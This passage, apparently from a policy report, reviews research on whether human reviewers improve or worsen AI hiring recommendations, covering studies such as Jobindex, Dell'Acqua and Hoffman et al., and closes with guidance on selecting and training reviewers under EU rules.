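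The high ratio for later manual searches is not good evidence either. Suppose a vacancy has ten suitable men and ten suitable women in the database, and the recruiter would find all 20 with or without the AI. The AI's list contains four of the men and two of the women, whom the recruiter contacts first. The later search then turns up the remaining six men and eight women. The recruiter contacts the same 20 people as they would have without the AI, but the later search on its own would suggest that the male-dominated list had prompted them to look for women. Only the total, 0.854, can show whether the final list changed.

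The most reliable comparison is between the AI's top picks and the people recruiters contacted for the same jobs, because the choice of jobs can't explain the difference. Where recruiters checked the AI's list, the ratio was 0.710 for its top picks and 0.854 for the people they contacted, a difference of about 0.14. Where they didn't check the list, the difference was about 0.13. Recruiters therefore improved on the AI by nearly the same amount whether or not they looked at its recommendations. The list probably did little to make them fairer, but there is no sign that they copied its imbalance into their final selections.

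### Why the recruiters chose more evenly than the AI

Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny produces fairer lists. In the skipped jobs, the ratio rose from 0.687 for candidates the recruiters viewed to 0.693 for those whose details they clicked on and 0.813 for those they contacted. The checked jobs showed a similar rise.

The number of clicks casts doubt on this explanation. Recruiters clicked on an average of 23.7 CVs per job and contacted 22.95 people. If they had clicked on everyone they contacted, they would have dropped less than one person per job at the last step. Even if that person were always a man, the ratio could not have risen from 0.69 to 0.81. Recruiters must have contacted many people after reading only the search result, which the system allows. The people they contacted were more evenly mixed by gender, but closer reading of CVs may not be the reason.

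Another possibility is that the best-matched candidates are a more balanced group. The AI's top picks were more balanced than its full list of 100, so picking the closest matches raised the ratio even without a recruiter. The AI's remaining imbalance may come from its training data. Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to recruiters' earlier approaches, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that this data came from a period when recruiters still saw names and photos.

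The paper also reports that the ratio for the checked jobs rose over the 27 months, and suggests that recruiters were learning to work with the recommendations. But the ratio for the AI's own lists in those jobs also rose, although Jobindex never retrained the model. A change in the database or in the jobs that recruiters chose to check would explain both trends.

Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio from job to job. This is mildly reassuring for an employer worried about a few prejudiced reviewers. But with about 23 contacts per job, the ratio varies a great deal by chance, so a recruiter with a consistent bias could be hard to detect.

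### What the Jobindex ratios leave out

About 41% of the CVs included a self-reported gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names for another 36%. Their method was almost always right about the names it could label, and the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender. Just under a quarter of the CVs still had no gender. A disproportionate share of these may belong to people whose names are rare in Denmark, so the results could be less accurate for immigrants.

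The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters treated equally suitable people equally. A separate analysis comes closer by comparing contacted candidates with all the CVs in the same job category. Women were overrepresented among those contacted in only 13 of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 0.73 for childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women. The mix of jobs therefore doesn't explain the whole shortfall. However, this analysis doesn't separate jobs where recruiters used the AI's list from jobs where they skipped it, and people in the same category can still differ in experience and location.

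Being contacted by a recruiter is also only an early step towards being hired. About 15% of the people contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively, and the rest did not reply. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so these data would not show if employers mostly chose men from evenly mixed lists.

The ratio also does not measure ability, since recruiters could reach a perfect 1 by contacting people at random. Kaya and Bogers found a very weak positive correlation (0.067) between a job's parity ratio and its share of positive replies, and they infer that fairness did not reduce accuracy. But a positive reply mainly shows that the candidate is interested, not that they would be good at the job.

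Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. This is common in research on company records, but it means the finding in favour of human oversight comes from a company that sells recruiters' work.

### A Swedish retailer where diversity fell

Evidence from another company suggests the opposite. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares the outcomes of traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers as it moved from the first to the second. The study uses large datasets of job applications and employment records.

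Algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity, although the company had intended to increase it. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to an unintended interaction between people and the algorithms rather than to bias in the algorithms. They use the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" for how recruiting managers respond when part of hiring becomes automated.

Even a fair tool could have this effect. Suppose a shop manager used to read 60 applications and deliberately interviewed people from different backgrounds. The manager now receives ten names from the tool, assumes the list is already fair, and picks the three people who seem most like the current staff. Even if each group had the same chance of reaching the list, they would not have the same chance of getting the job, and an audit of the tool would not detect the difference.

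The company was changing its recruitment during the period studied, so the comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. Other changes, such as a shift in who applied or which shops were hiring, could also have affected diversity. Still, the study covers a part of the process that Jobindex's data do not. An employer that wants to detect this problem has to compare selection rates both when the tool forwards candidates and when managers hire.

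### When AI holds the interview and a person decides

Randomised trials avoid the problem of recruiters choosing when to use the AI. The largest ones test AI-led interviews, but they give the human decision-makers different material, which affects what the trials can show about oversight.

| Trial | What the AI did | What the recruiter saw | What the recruiter decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice interviews in the Philippines, 2025 | Held the interview, gave no score | Transcript, audio recording and test scores | A score for the interview, then whether to offer a job |
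| Technical jobs, first experiment | Held the interview and rated skills | CV, CV score and AI report | Whom to shortlist |
| Technical jobs, second experiment | The same, and marked each interview as a pass or not | The same, plus the pass mark | Whom to shortlist |

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the first of these trials. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines, randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. A third group could choose between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and applicants then took a language and analytical test.

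After each interview, a recruiter reviewed the material, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer. This was the recruiter who had held the interview or, if the AI had led it, one who had not spoken to the applicant. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, but the AI gave them no hiring recommendations.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group. Of all applicants, 5.42% in the AI group and 4.62% in the human group were still in the job a month after starting. Retention was 6% better in the AI group among everyone who accepted an offer, whether or not they started work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, wrongly applies that figure to only those who accepted and started. Among those who did start, about 82% of both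 groups were still there after a month, so the AI interviews led to more hires, who stayed equally long. According to the revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), these hires were no less productive.

The recruiters did not accept the AI's interviews uncritically. They scored AI-led interviews slightly higher than human-led ones, with an average of 2.01 compared with 1.90, but relied less on those scores when making offers. In the walk-in centres, where recruiters had to record scores, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with a 9.1 percentage point higher chance of an offer after a human-led interview and a 4.4 point higher chance after an AI-led one. The gap was smaller after controlling for the applicants' characteristics, the recruiter and the job, at 10.0 points compared with 7.1. Recruiters also put more weight on the language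 test when the AI had done the interview.

The recruiters also took longer to decide after AI-led interviews. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start the job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI-led interview and 2.6 days after a human-led one. These figures include time in a queue, so the difference shows that automating interviews can create a backlog of interviews for people to review, but not that the recruiters read more carefully.

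Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG on 1 August 2025, nearly two months after the experiment's data collection ended. The random assignment and the size of the trial still make the main result fairly convincing. It shows that people can make good decisions with information an AI has gathered, but the trial did not test whether they can correct an AI's judgement about a person, because the AI did not give them one.

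### When the recruiter also sees the AI's ratings

The trials in *Better Together* come closer to ordinary oversight because the AI also assessed the candidates. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company whose system they tested. A revised version adds an experiment that separates the value of the AI's report from the effect of applicants dropping out.

In this experiment, all 1,108 candidates for four kinds of technical job had completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the candidates between two groups of recruiters. One group saw CVs and an automated score for how well each CV matched the job. The other also saw the AI's report, which included a rating for each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score, an assessment of the likelihood of cheating, and links to the video and transcript.

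Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without seeing the report or knowing which group had chosen them. If those who did not turn up are counted as failures, 46% of the candidates chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5. The true benefit could be much smaller, because there were only 140 finalists. Some of the difference may also be due to the recruiters themselves, since each worked in only one group.

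Recruiters typically took the AI's ratings into account without using the link to the video and transcript to check them against what the candidate had said. Their trust may have been reasonable, because an outside developer who read 60 of the transcripts from the second experiment agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any skill in a required technology. The better shortlists are evidence that the report was useful, but not that recruiters could find mistakes in it. The trial also had no group in which the AI chose the shortlist alone, so it can't show whether the recruiters added anything to the AI's ratings.

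One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed added AI summaries to candidates' files with little apparent checking, which leaves the hiring manager to review material the recruiter has not verified.

The second experiment shows how a recommendation can become a cut-off without anyone deciding that it should. Of 25,536 applicants invited to an AI interview for a junior developer job, 287 received a pass mark. Recruiters could shortlist any of the 25,536, but they concentrated on those who had completed the interview and passed. The first version of *Better Together*, from July 2025, described the pass mark as the threshold for reaching the recruiters. The revised version calls it a signal that recruiters could use, though the difference hardly mattered for applicants without a pass mark.

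Of the 35 finalists from this route, 54% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 34% of the 35 from the conventional route. A test that reshuffled the finalists between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.149, so a gap this large could fairly easily arise by chance. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics strengthened the evidence, giving a p-value of 0.031.

Applicants may value a human decision even when it doesn't change the outcome. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI rejection. An employer therefore can't treat satisfied applicants as evidence that its reviewers are catching errors.

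### Why reviewers look better at Jobindex than in experiments

Participants in the University of Washington experiment copied a moderately biased tool almost exactly, while Jobindex's recruiters did not copy theirs. Several differences between the settings could explain this, but only some of them can be tested with the Jobindex data.

Jobindex's recruiters could find candidates for themselves, whereas the Washington participants could choose only from the people on their screen. The ratio was 0.791 for contacts from the AI's list, 0.876 for contacts from later searches and 0.854 overall, which implies that only about a quarter of the contacts came from the AI's list. Independent search probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, but not all of it, because the people recruiters picked from the AI's list were also more evenly mixed than the AI's top picks.

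Hiding names may also have helped, by making it harder for recruiters to apply their own stereotypes. Jobindex hid names and photos throughout the 27 months, so there is no period with visible names for comparison. The effects of the recruiters' experience and their responsibility for the result are also hard to separate, because all the recruiters were professionals doing their jobs.

Recruiters at Jobindex may also have faced fewer close choices that a recommendation could settle, because a recruiter who contacts 23 people doesn't have to choose between two good candidates. But nobody independently assessed which candidates in the Jobindex database were suitable, so the data can't show how often recruiters faced close choices.

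Jobindex's recruiters already chose more evenly than their tool, but elsewhere the tool may be more even than the recruiters. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same interviews for US technology jobs. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores. Recruiters who overrode that tool in favour of their own judgement would probably have shortlisted fewer women.

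Jobindex could settle part of the question by showing the AI's list for a random half of its jobs. Until someone runs such a trial, employers should be careful about applying the result to their own recruitment. If a company's managers see ten named applicants chosen by a tool and have no practical way to look at the others, their situation is closer to the Washington experiment than to Jobindex.

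## Reviewing for mistakes about ability

Employers can't easily tell whether reviewers correct a tool's mistakes about ability, because they rarely learn how good the rejected applicants were. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by building job applications from the records of people whose ability an official survey had already measured.

### 44 CVs and a mathematics score

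The survey was the OECD's international assessment of adult skills, which includes a mathematics test. Dell'Acqua turned its records into applications for a software engineering job and told recruiters to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The correct decision was to interview everyone who scored above a set threshold on the test and reject everyone else.

The 181 recruiters came from an online platform for freelancers and had each worked in HR for at least a year. Dell'Acqua paid them for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter assessed 44 CVs. The first 12 were practice, with feedback after every decision. The other 32 counted towards the results and came without feedback. Recruiters who had an AI tool received its advice from the fifth CV onwards.

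Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One had no AI, and another had a tool that revealed the right answer. The other two had real algorithms, one right about 75% of the time and the other about 85%. The more accurate one was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study with the same data. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their tool was.

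| Recruiters' tool | Tool's accuracy alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Right answers | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The accuracy and time figures for the three tools are the averages for recruiters without AI plus each tool's estimated effect. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

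### Did the better tool make recruiters less accurate?

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The evidence for this is poor if accuracy means the share of decisions that were correct. The two groups differed by one percentage point on that measure (p = 0.52), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

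The conclusion depends on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 10. Recruiters without AI averaged 7.08. The better tool raised this by 0.08 and the weaker one by 0.29. The p-value for the difference was 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and for accuracy on the first four CVs. Dell’Acqua had registered both measures in advance, so the second wasn't chosen to fit the results. But a recruiter who is less confident when wrongly rejecting an applicant scores higher on this measure, even though the applicant is still rejected.

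*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Dell'Acqua's own institute at Harvard, the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking". That description fits the time measurements better than the accuracy ones. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent ten seconds (50%) longer on each CV than those without AI, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But they did not open noticeably more of each application. Recruiters had to click to reveal sections of a CV, and those in every group clicked about eight times.

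The time measurements also complicate the idea that a better tool makes recruiters fall asleep. Recruiters with the better tool took 19 seconds per CV, and those with no tool took 20. Compared with having no tool, the weaker tool made recruiters work more, while the better one made little difference. Nobody was short of time, since an hour for 44 CVs allows over 80 seconds each.

Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker tool. Their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored CVs and 3.1 in the second, so any learning probably happened during practice. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced in HR gained 3.1 points from the weaker tool and the others gained 0.4, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience caused the difference. When the tool revealed the right answers, the experienced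 recruiters gained less than the others because they overrode it more.

Even recruiters who had read that their tool was right in more than 99% of cases rejected its advice about 15% of the time, and every rejection was a mistake.

### Why a better tool can worsen the joint result

Dell’Acqua explains the theory behind the experiment using a model of a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. The machine gives each candidate a signal between 0 and 1, where a high value suggests a suitable candidate. The reviewer can act on the signal or check. In the model, checking always reveals the truth.

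A number *a* stands for the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as *a* grows, suitable candidates cluster near 1 and unsuitable ones near 0. If half of all candidates are suitable, a signal *s* makes the odds that a candidate is suitable

(s / (1 − s))^(a − 1) to 1.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and checking costs 0.2. Checking is then worthwhile only if the risk of error without it is at least 0.2. Once the odds pass 4 to 1 in either direction, the reviewer simply follows the machine. The signal *t* at which this happens for a promising candidate satisfies

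t / (1 − t) = 4^(1 / (a − 1)).

Errors remain only for unsuitable candidates with a signal above *t* and suitable ones with a signal below 1 − *t*. The probability of such a signal is (1 − *t*)^*a* for both kinds of candidate, so that is also the final error rate. For a machine with *a* = 2, which is right 75% of the time on its own, *t* is 0.8 and the final error rate is 0.2 squared, or 4%.

| Precision *a* | Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the reviewer checks | Errors among the unchecked | Final error rate |
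|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

With a poor machine, the reviewer is nearly always in doubt and checks nine candidates out of ten. The reviewer doubts a better machine less often and checks only four in ten. The machine's advice on the unchecked candidates is now wrong half as often, but there are six times as many of them, so the total number of errors triples. The total falls again only when the machine becomes so good that its remaining errors are rare.

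Each improvement in the machine makes the reviewer in this model better off, counting the effort saved. The reviewer is not lazy or careless. Checking takes the reviewer effort, while much of the harm from an error falls on the rejected applicant and the employer.

In the model, a better machine can worsen the joint result, depending on how much effort checking takes. For machines as accurate as the two in the experiment, with the effort of checking set at 0.2, the final error rate is 4.0% with the weaker machine and 4.1% with the better one, which is no real difference. At 0.05, the better machine more than doubles the error rate, from 0.25% to 0.6%. At 0.4, it cuts the error rate from 16% to about 11%.

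Other research supports the idea that reviewers respond to what is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that offering people money for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice and improved the answers they gave with that advice.

The prediction can reverse under a different assumption about what reviewers do with the time they save. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who uses that time to complete more projects. In their model, better AI always raises total output if the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, but output can fall if the worker overrates the AI and puts in too little effort. This makes it important for employers to tell reviewers how accurate the tool is on the current vacancy, not only how well it did in the vendor's tests.

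The most important assumption is that checking always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua made it to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. But it also means that a reviewer can never make the machine's result worse, so distrusting the machine never adds errors. The experiment's recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, so when they relied on their own reading of the CV instead of a tool that was right 85% of the time, they were usually replacing a better judgement with a worse one.

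### Collins's objection

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same experiment. By Collins's account, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. The better tool would have been right 85% of the time without human changes to its recommendations. Collins therefore argues that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

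These figures match the paper's tables. Collins had to assume that the effects were in percentage points, and the published regression equation confirms that they were. The recruiters improved on their own accuracy by two percentage points but were still ten points less accurate than the tool.

The share of recommendations that recruiters followed gives a rough idea of how this happened. In 100 decisions, the better tool was right 85 times, and recruiters overrode it about 26 times. To finish with about 74 or 75 correct decisions, they must have fixed around 8 of its 15 mistakes and spoiled around 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. They caught about half of the tool's errors, but their overrides made the decisions less accurate overall.

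For the weaker tool, the same calculation implies that recruiters fixed 24 of its 25 mistakes but overrode 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who misjudge more than a quarter of CVs on their own are very unlikely to have caught nearly every mistake, so the published rate of following that tool may not measure simple agreement. This also makes the breakdown for the better tool less certain, but it doesn't affect the gap between 85% and 74%.

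Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. The instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than the percentages. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously. Collins is more confident in the findings on time and effort, which is reasonable because those effects were much larger.

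The comparison favours the algorithms in one way. Their developers trained them on the same survey to predict the same mathematics score, whereas recruiters rarely hire for mathematics alone, and those in the comparison had no interviews to use.

### Managers who overruled a job test

The managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) had that extra information. The study covers 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. HR managers had the rating, the applicant's CV and their own impressions from the interview. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

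The main measure of success was how long the new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened workers' stays by about 25%, so its ratings evidently contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at managers who hired lower-rated applicants while better-rated ones were available. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow has passed over two greens for that yellow, which counts as two overrides. The maximum is six, from hiring both yellows over all three greens, so this manager's override rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

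Managers who frequently overrode the test hired people who left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6 to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had overridden the test only when they had information it lacked, more overrides should have been associated with longer stays.

Managers were not assigned override rates at random, so other explanations are possible. Hoffman and colleagues tested several:

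- **Weak greens.** A manager might pick a yellow because that month's greens happened to be poor. But greens whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over in favour of reds stayed 14% longer than those reds.
- **Productivity.** Managers might accept shorter stays in return for faster workers. Among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, there was no sign that overrides brought in more productive people.
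- **Refused offers.** The data do not include job offers, so a yellow hired after every green had declined looks like an override. The result held when the comparison included only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

The evidence is fairly persuasive for this kind of work. But the results are averages, so they do not show that every override was a mistake or that the firms would have done best with none. Some managers may have had good reasons for overriding. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The HR managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

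Human screeners did even worse in a field experiment on a more skilled job. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied a large company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about whom to interview. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been picked. When Cowgill combined the two judgements to predict interview results, the algorithm's judgement received nearly all the weight. Cowgill found no group of candidates whom the screeners judged better than the algorithm did.

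### Combinations of people and AI in other fields

The same pattern appears well beyond hiring. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper expresses each difference in performance as an effect size, where 1 equals one standard deviation.

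People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as shortlisting does.

The average combines two very different situations. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. They could identify birds in photographs 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI.

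Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. This would explain why a reviewer's skill matters both in judging the file and in choosing which recommendations to question.

The problem has not eased with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that it was fading. In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure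 comes from only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself.

An employer can't use either review to predict what will happen with a particular tool, because the results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison with "the better of the two" also requires knowing which one is better. Researchers learn this from the experiment's results, but an employer has to decide beforehand, often with only the vendor's accuracy figure.

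### The case for removing reviewers

These findings suggest that if a tool predicts performance better than reviewers do, and reviewers can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, their overrides will replace good decisions with bad ones. The employer pays for the reviewers' time and gets worse hires, and some suitable applicants lose an interview.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool overall can still make decisions more accurate. When the choice is simply to interview or reject, overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. A reviewer who overrides five recommendations in 100 and is right about four of them corrects four mistakes and adds one. That raises accuracy by three percentage points, even if the reviewer would have done far worse than the tool on the other 95. In Dell'Acqua's experiment with the better tool, probably about three in ten overrides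 were right.

People can be very poor at choosing which AI recommendations to override. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how people want to appear to others. Some participants replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. An employer that treats a high override rate as proof of independent judgement could encourage overrides like these.

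Overriding too few recommendations is no better if the reviewer accepts wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right but did not clearly improve where it was wrong, which is where a reviewer is supposed to help.

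The argument is strongest when the reviewer reads the same CV as the tool, the employer has reliable data on how past hires performed, and the tool has done well on that data. It is weak when nobody has tested the tool on the job in question, which is the case for many employers.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that these studies define success too narrowly. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to ignore everything except mathematics, and Hoffman and colleagues mostly measured how long people stayed in the job. A good colleague may train newcomers well or calm an angry customer, and a tool that predicts one number will miss these strengths. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that many of the experiments in their 2024 review relied on a single measure of accuracy.

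This reply is weaker against Cowgill, who measured interview results, acceptance of offers and productivity at work, and found that the algorithm did better on nearly all of them. Part of its advantage came from picking candidates with better soft skills, such as leadership, which recruiters often think they are especially good at judging. An employer that makes this reply should therefore be able to name the quality the tool overlooks and show that its reviewers recognise it.

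Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose a tool screening 1,000 applicants misses 100 suitable candidates and wrongly forwards 50 unsuitable ones, giving an accuracy of 85%. Reviewers reduce the missed candidates to 40 but raise the wrongly forwarded ones to 160, so accuracy falls to 80%. But a wrongly forwarded candidate takes up an interview, while a missed one may have been the best person for the job. If missing a candidate is at least twice as bad as forwarding one wrongly, the reviewers have improved the result.

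Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when AI is more accurate on average. The benefit depends on people preventing those errors, so an employer has to find out which errors its reviewers actually prevent.

The best reason to expect a reviewer to add something is that people can have information the AI lacks. A recruiter may know that the team has just lost its only Polish speaker, or may phone a former manager and learn that an applicant ran the department for a year without the title. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a hiring process in which an algorithm screens applicants and a manager then chooses among them. If the accuracy of each stays the same, the quality of hires falls as the manager's scores become more like the algorithm's,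 because the manager increasingly repeats what the algorithm has already found. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the choice between people, AI and a combination also depends partly on how much their information overlaps.

By this reasoning, a reviewer who only rereads the CV that the tool has scored, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, is in the worst position to help. Yet the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had met the applicants and still did worse when they overrode the test more often. Private information is evidently not enough, since people can give too much weight to a pleasant conversation.

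One response is to divide the work between the person and the tool. The 2024 review found only three experiments that did this, and their small average gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, but they warn that other features of those experiments may explain the improvement.

Conditions also change after someone has measured a tool's accuracy. A hospital may switch to a new records system while its tool keeps rewarding experience with the old one, or applicants may learn which phrases raise their scores. A reviewer who knows the job could notice such a change before it shows up in the data. Cowgill's research adds another reason to keep people making some of the choices. Human screeners had been inconsistent enough to interview some unconventional candidates, and without those interviews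 the algorithm could not have learned that such candidates did well.

This supports keeping some human choice in the process, but not necessarily having a person review every recommendation. Deliberately selecting some applicants with uncertain prospects for interviews, as Li and colleagues' algorithm does, would supply the same information more efficiently.

Reviewers can also get better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that most of the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 review were not designed to help people learn, for example by telling them how their decisions turned out. In the experiments that did give such feedback, people and AI together did somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative. Recruiters who never hear how their overrides turned out may be performing worse than they could.

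Another reply, that someone must be accountable for the decision, would hold even if the tool were more accurate in every respect. That person has to be able to explain a rejection, hear the applicant's objection and change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR would also limit how far an employer in the EU could follow Collins's advice and let the tool reject applicants by itself. Some would add that choosing whom to work with is valuable in itself, however well a machine could predict the outcome.

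Still, applicants have an interest in accurate decisions as well as human ones. By the rough count above, recruiters with the better tool overrode about 18 correct recommendations in every 100. Being able to name the person responsible does little for a suitable applicant rejected this way. An employer with a well-tested tool could ask reviewers to base each override on something the tool did not know or could not assess, such as a reference or an unusual career path. The employer would have to word that rule carefully so that the review still counts as meaningful under Article 22.

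## Choosing the reviewers and arranging how they work

A reviewer can improve on a tool's recommendation only by using information the tool lacks or by judging the same facts better. Article 26(2) requires employers to appoint people with competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't specify who these people should be, what they may decide alone, or whether they see the score before or after the CV.

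### Recruiter, hiring manager or separate checker

A recruiter usually reads more applications than anyone else in the organisation and is the most likely to notice that a tool keeps marking down applicants with one kind of career. But recruiters often work to speed targets, and many, like the HR managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study, never find out how the people they picked turned out.

The hiring manager knows the job and later sees the new worker doing it, so this reviewer has the best chance of learning from mistakes. A manager who hires twice a year learns slowly, though, and may never see enough of the tool's output to recognise a pattern. Managers are also choosing their own colleagues and may favour people like their current ones.

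A separate checker, such as someone from another HR team, has no vacancy to fill and can compare the tool's output across many vacancies. But this person usually knows too little about the job to judge whether an unusual CV is a good one. A checker who reports to the head of recruitment also isn't very independent. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed limiting or rotating overseers' terms of office so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they check. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data, cites this proposal in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

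Hiring experiments mostly compare tools rather than kinds of reviewer, so the choice of reviewers is based more on reasoning than on evidence. A sensible division is for the recruiter and the hiring manager to judge individual applicants, while the checker rereads some of the rejections and looks at the totals. In a firm too small for a checker, two recruiters can check each other's vacancies in the same way.

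### What reviewers have to know

Reviewers need to know which job requirements are essential and what would show that someone meets them. For a warehouse job, they should know whether a new hire needs a forklift licence on the first day or can take a course the firm pays for. They also need to know what the tool's score measures and leaves out, how accurate it has been for similar vacancies, and which applicants it tends to be wrong about.

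The EDPS also recommends that training cover what reviewers should do after rejecting a recommendation and which kind of error they should look for. In screening, that error is usually overlooking a suitable candidate.

An HR department should test its reviewers' understanding of the tool on the actual screen they will use, because asking them whether they understand it is unreliable. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard modelled on a real product that ranks applicants. The managers answered five factual questions about it with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Random guessing would produce about 1.7 correct answers. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low averaged 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the experimental group, while those who rated it as high averaged 2.0 to 2.5.

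Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), also wants training to end with an assessment. Its guide to Article 14 proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the tool deliberately makes some wrong recommendations so that the employer can see whether reviewers notice them. The guide isn't binding, and it cites technical standards but no studies. Its worked examples are a welfare payment system and an insulin pump.

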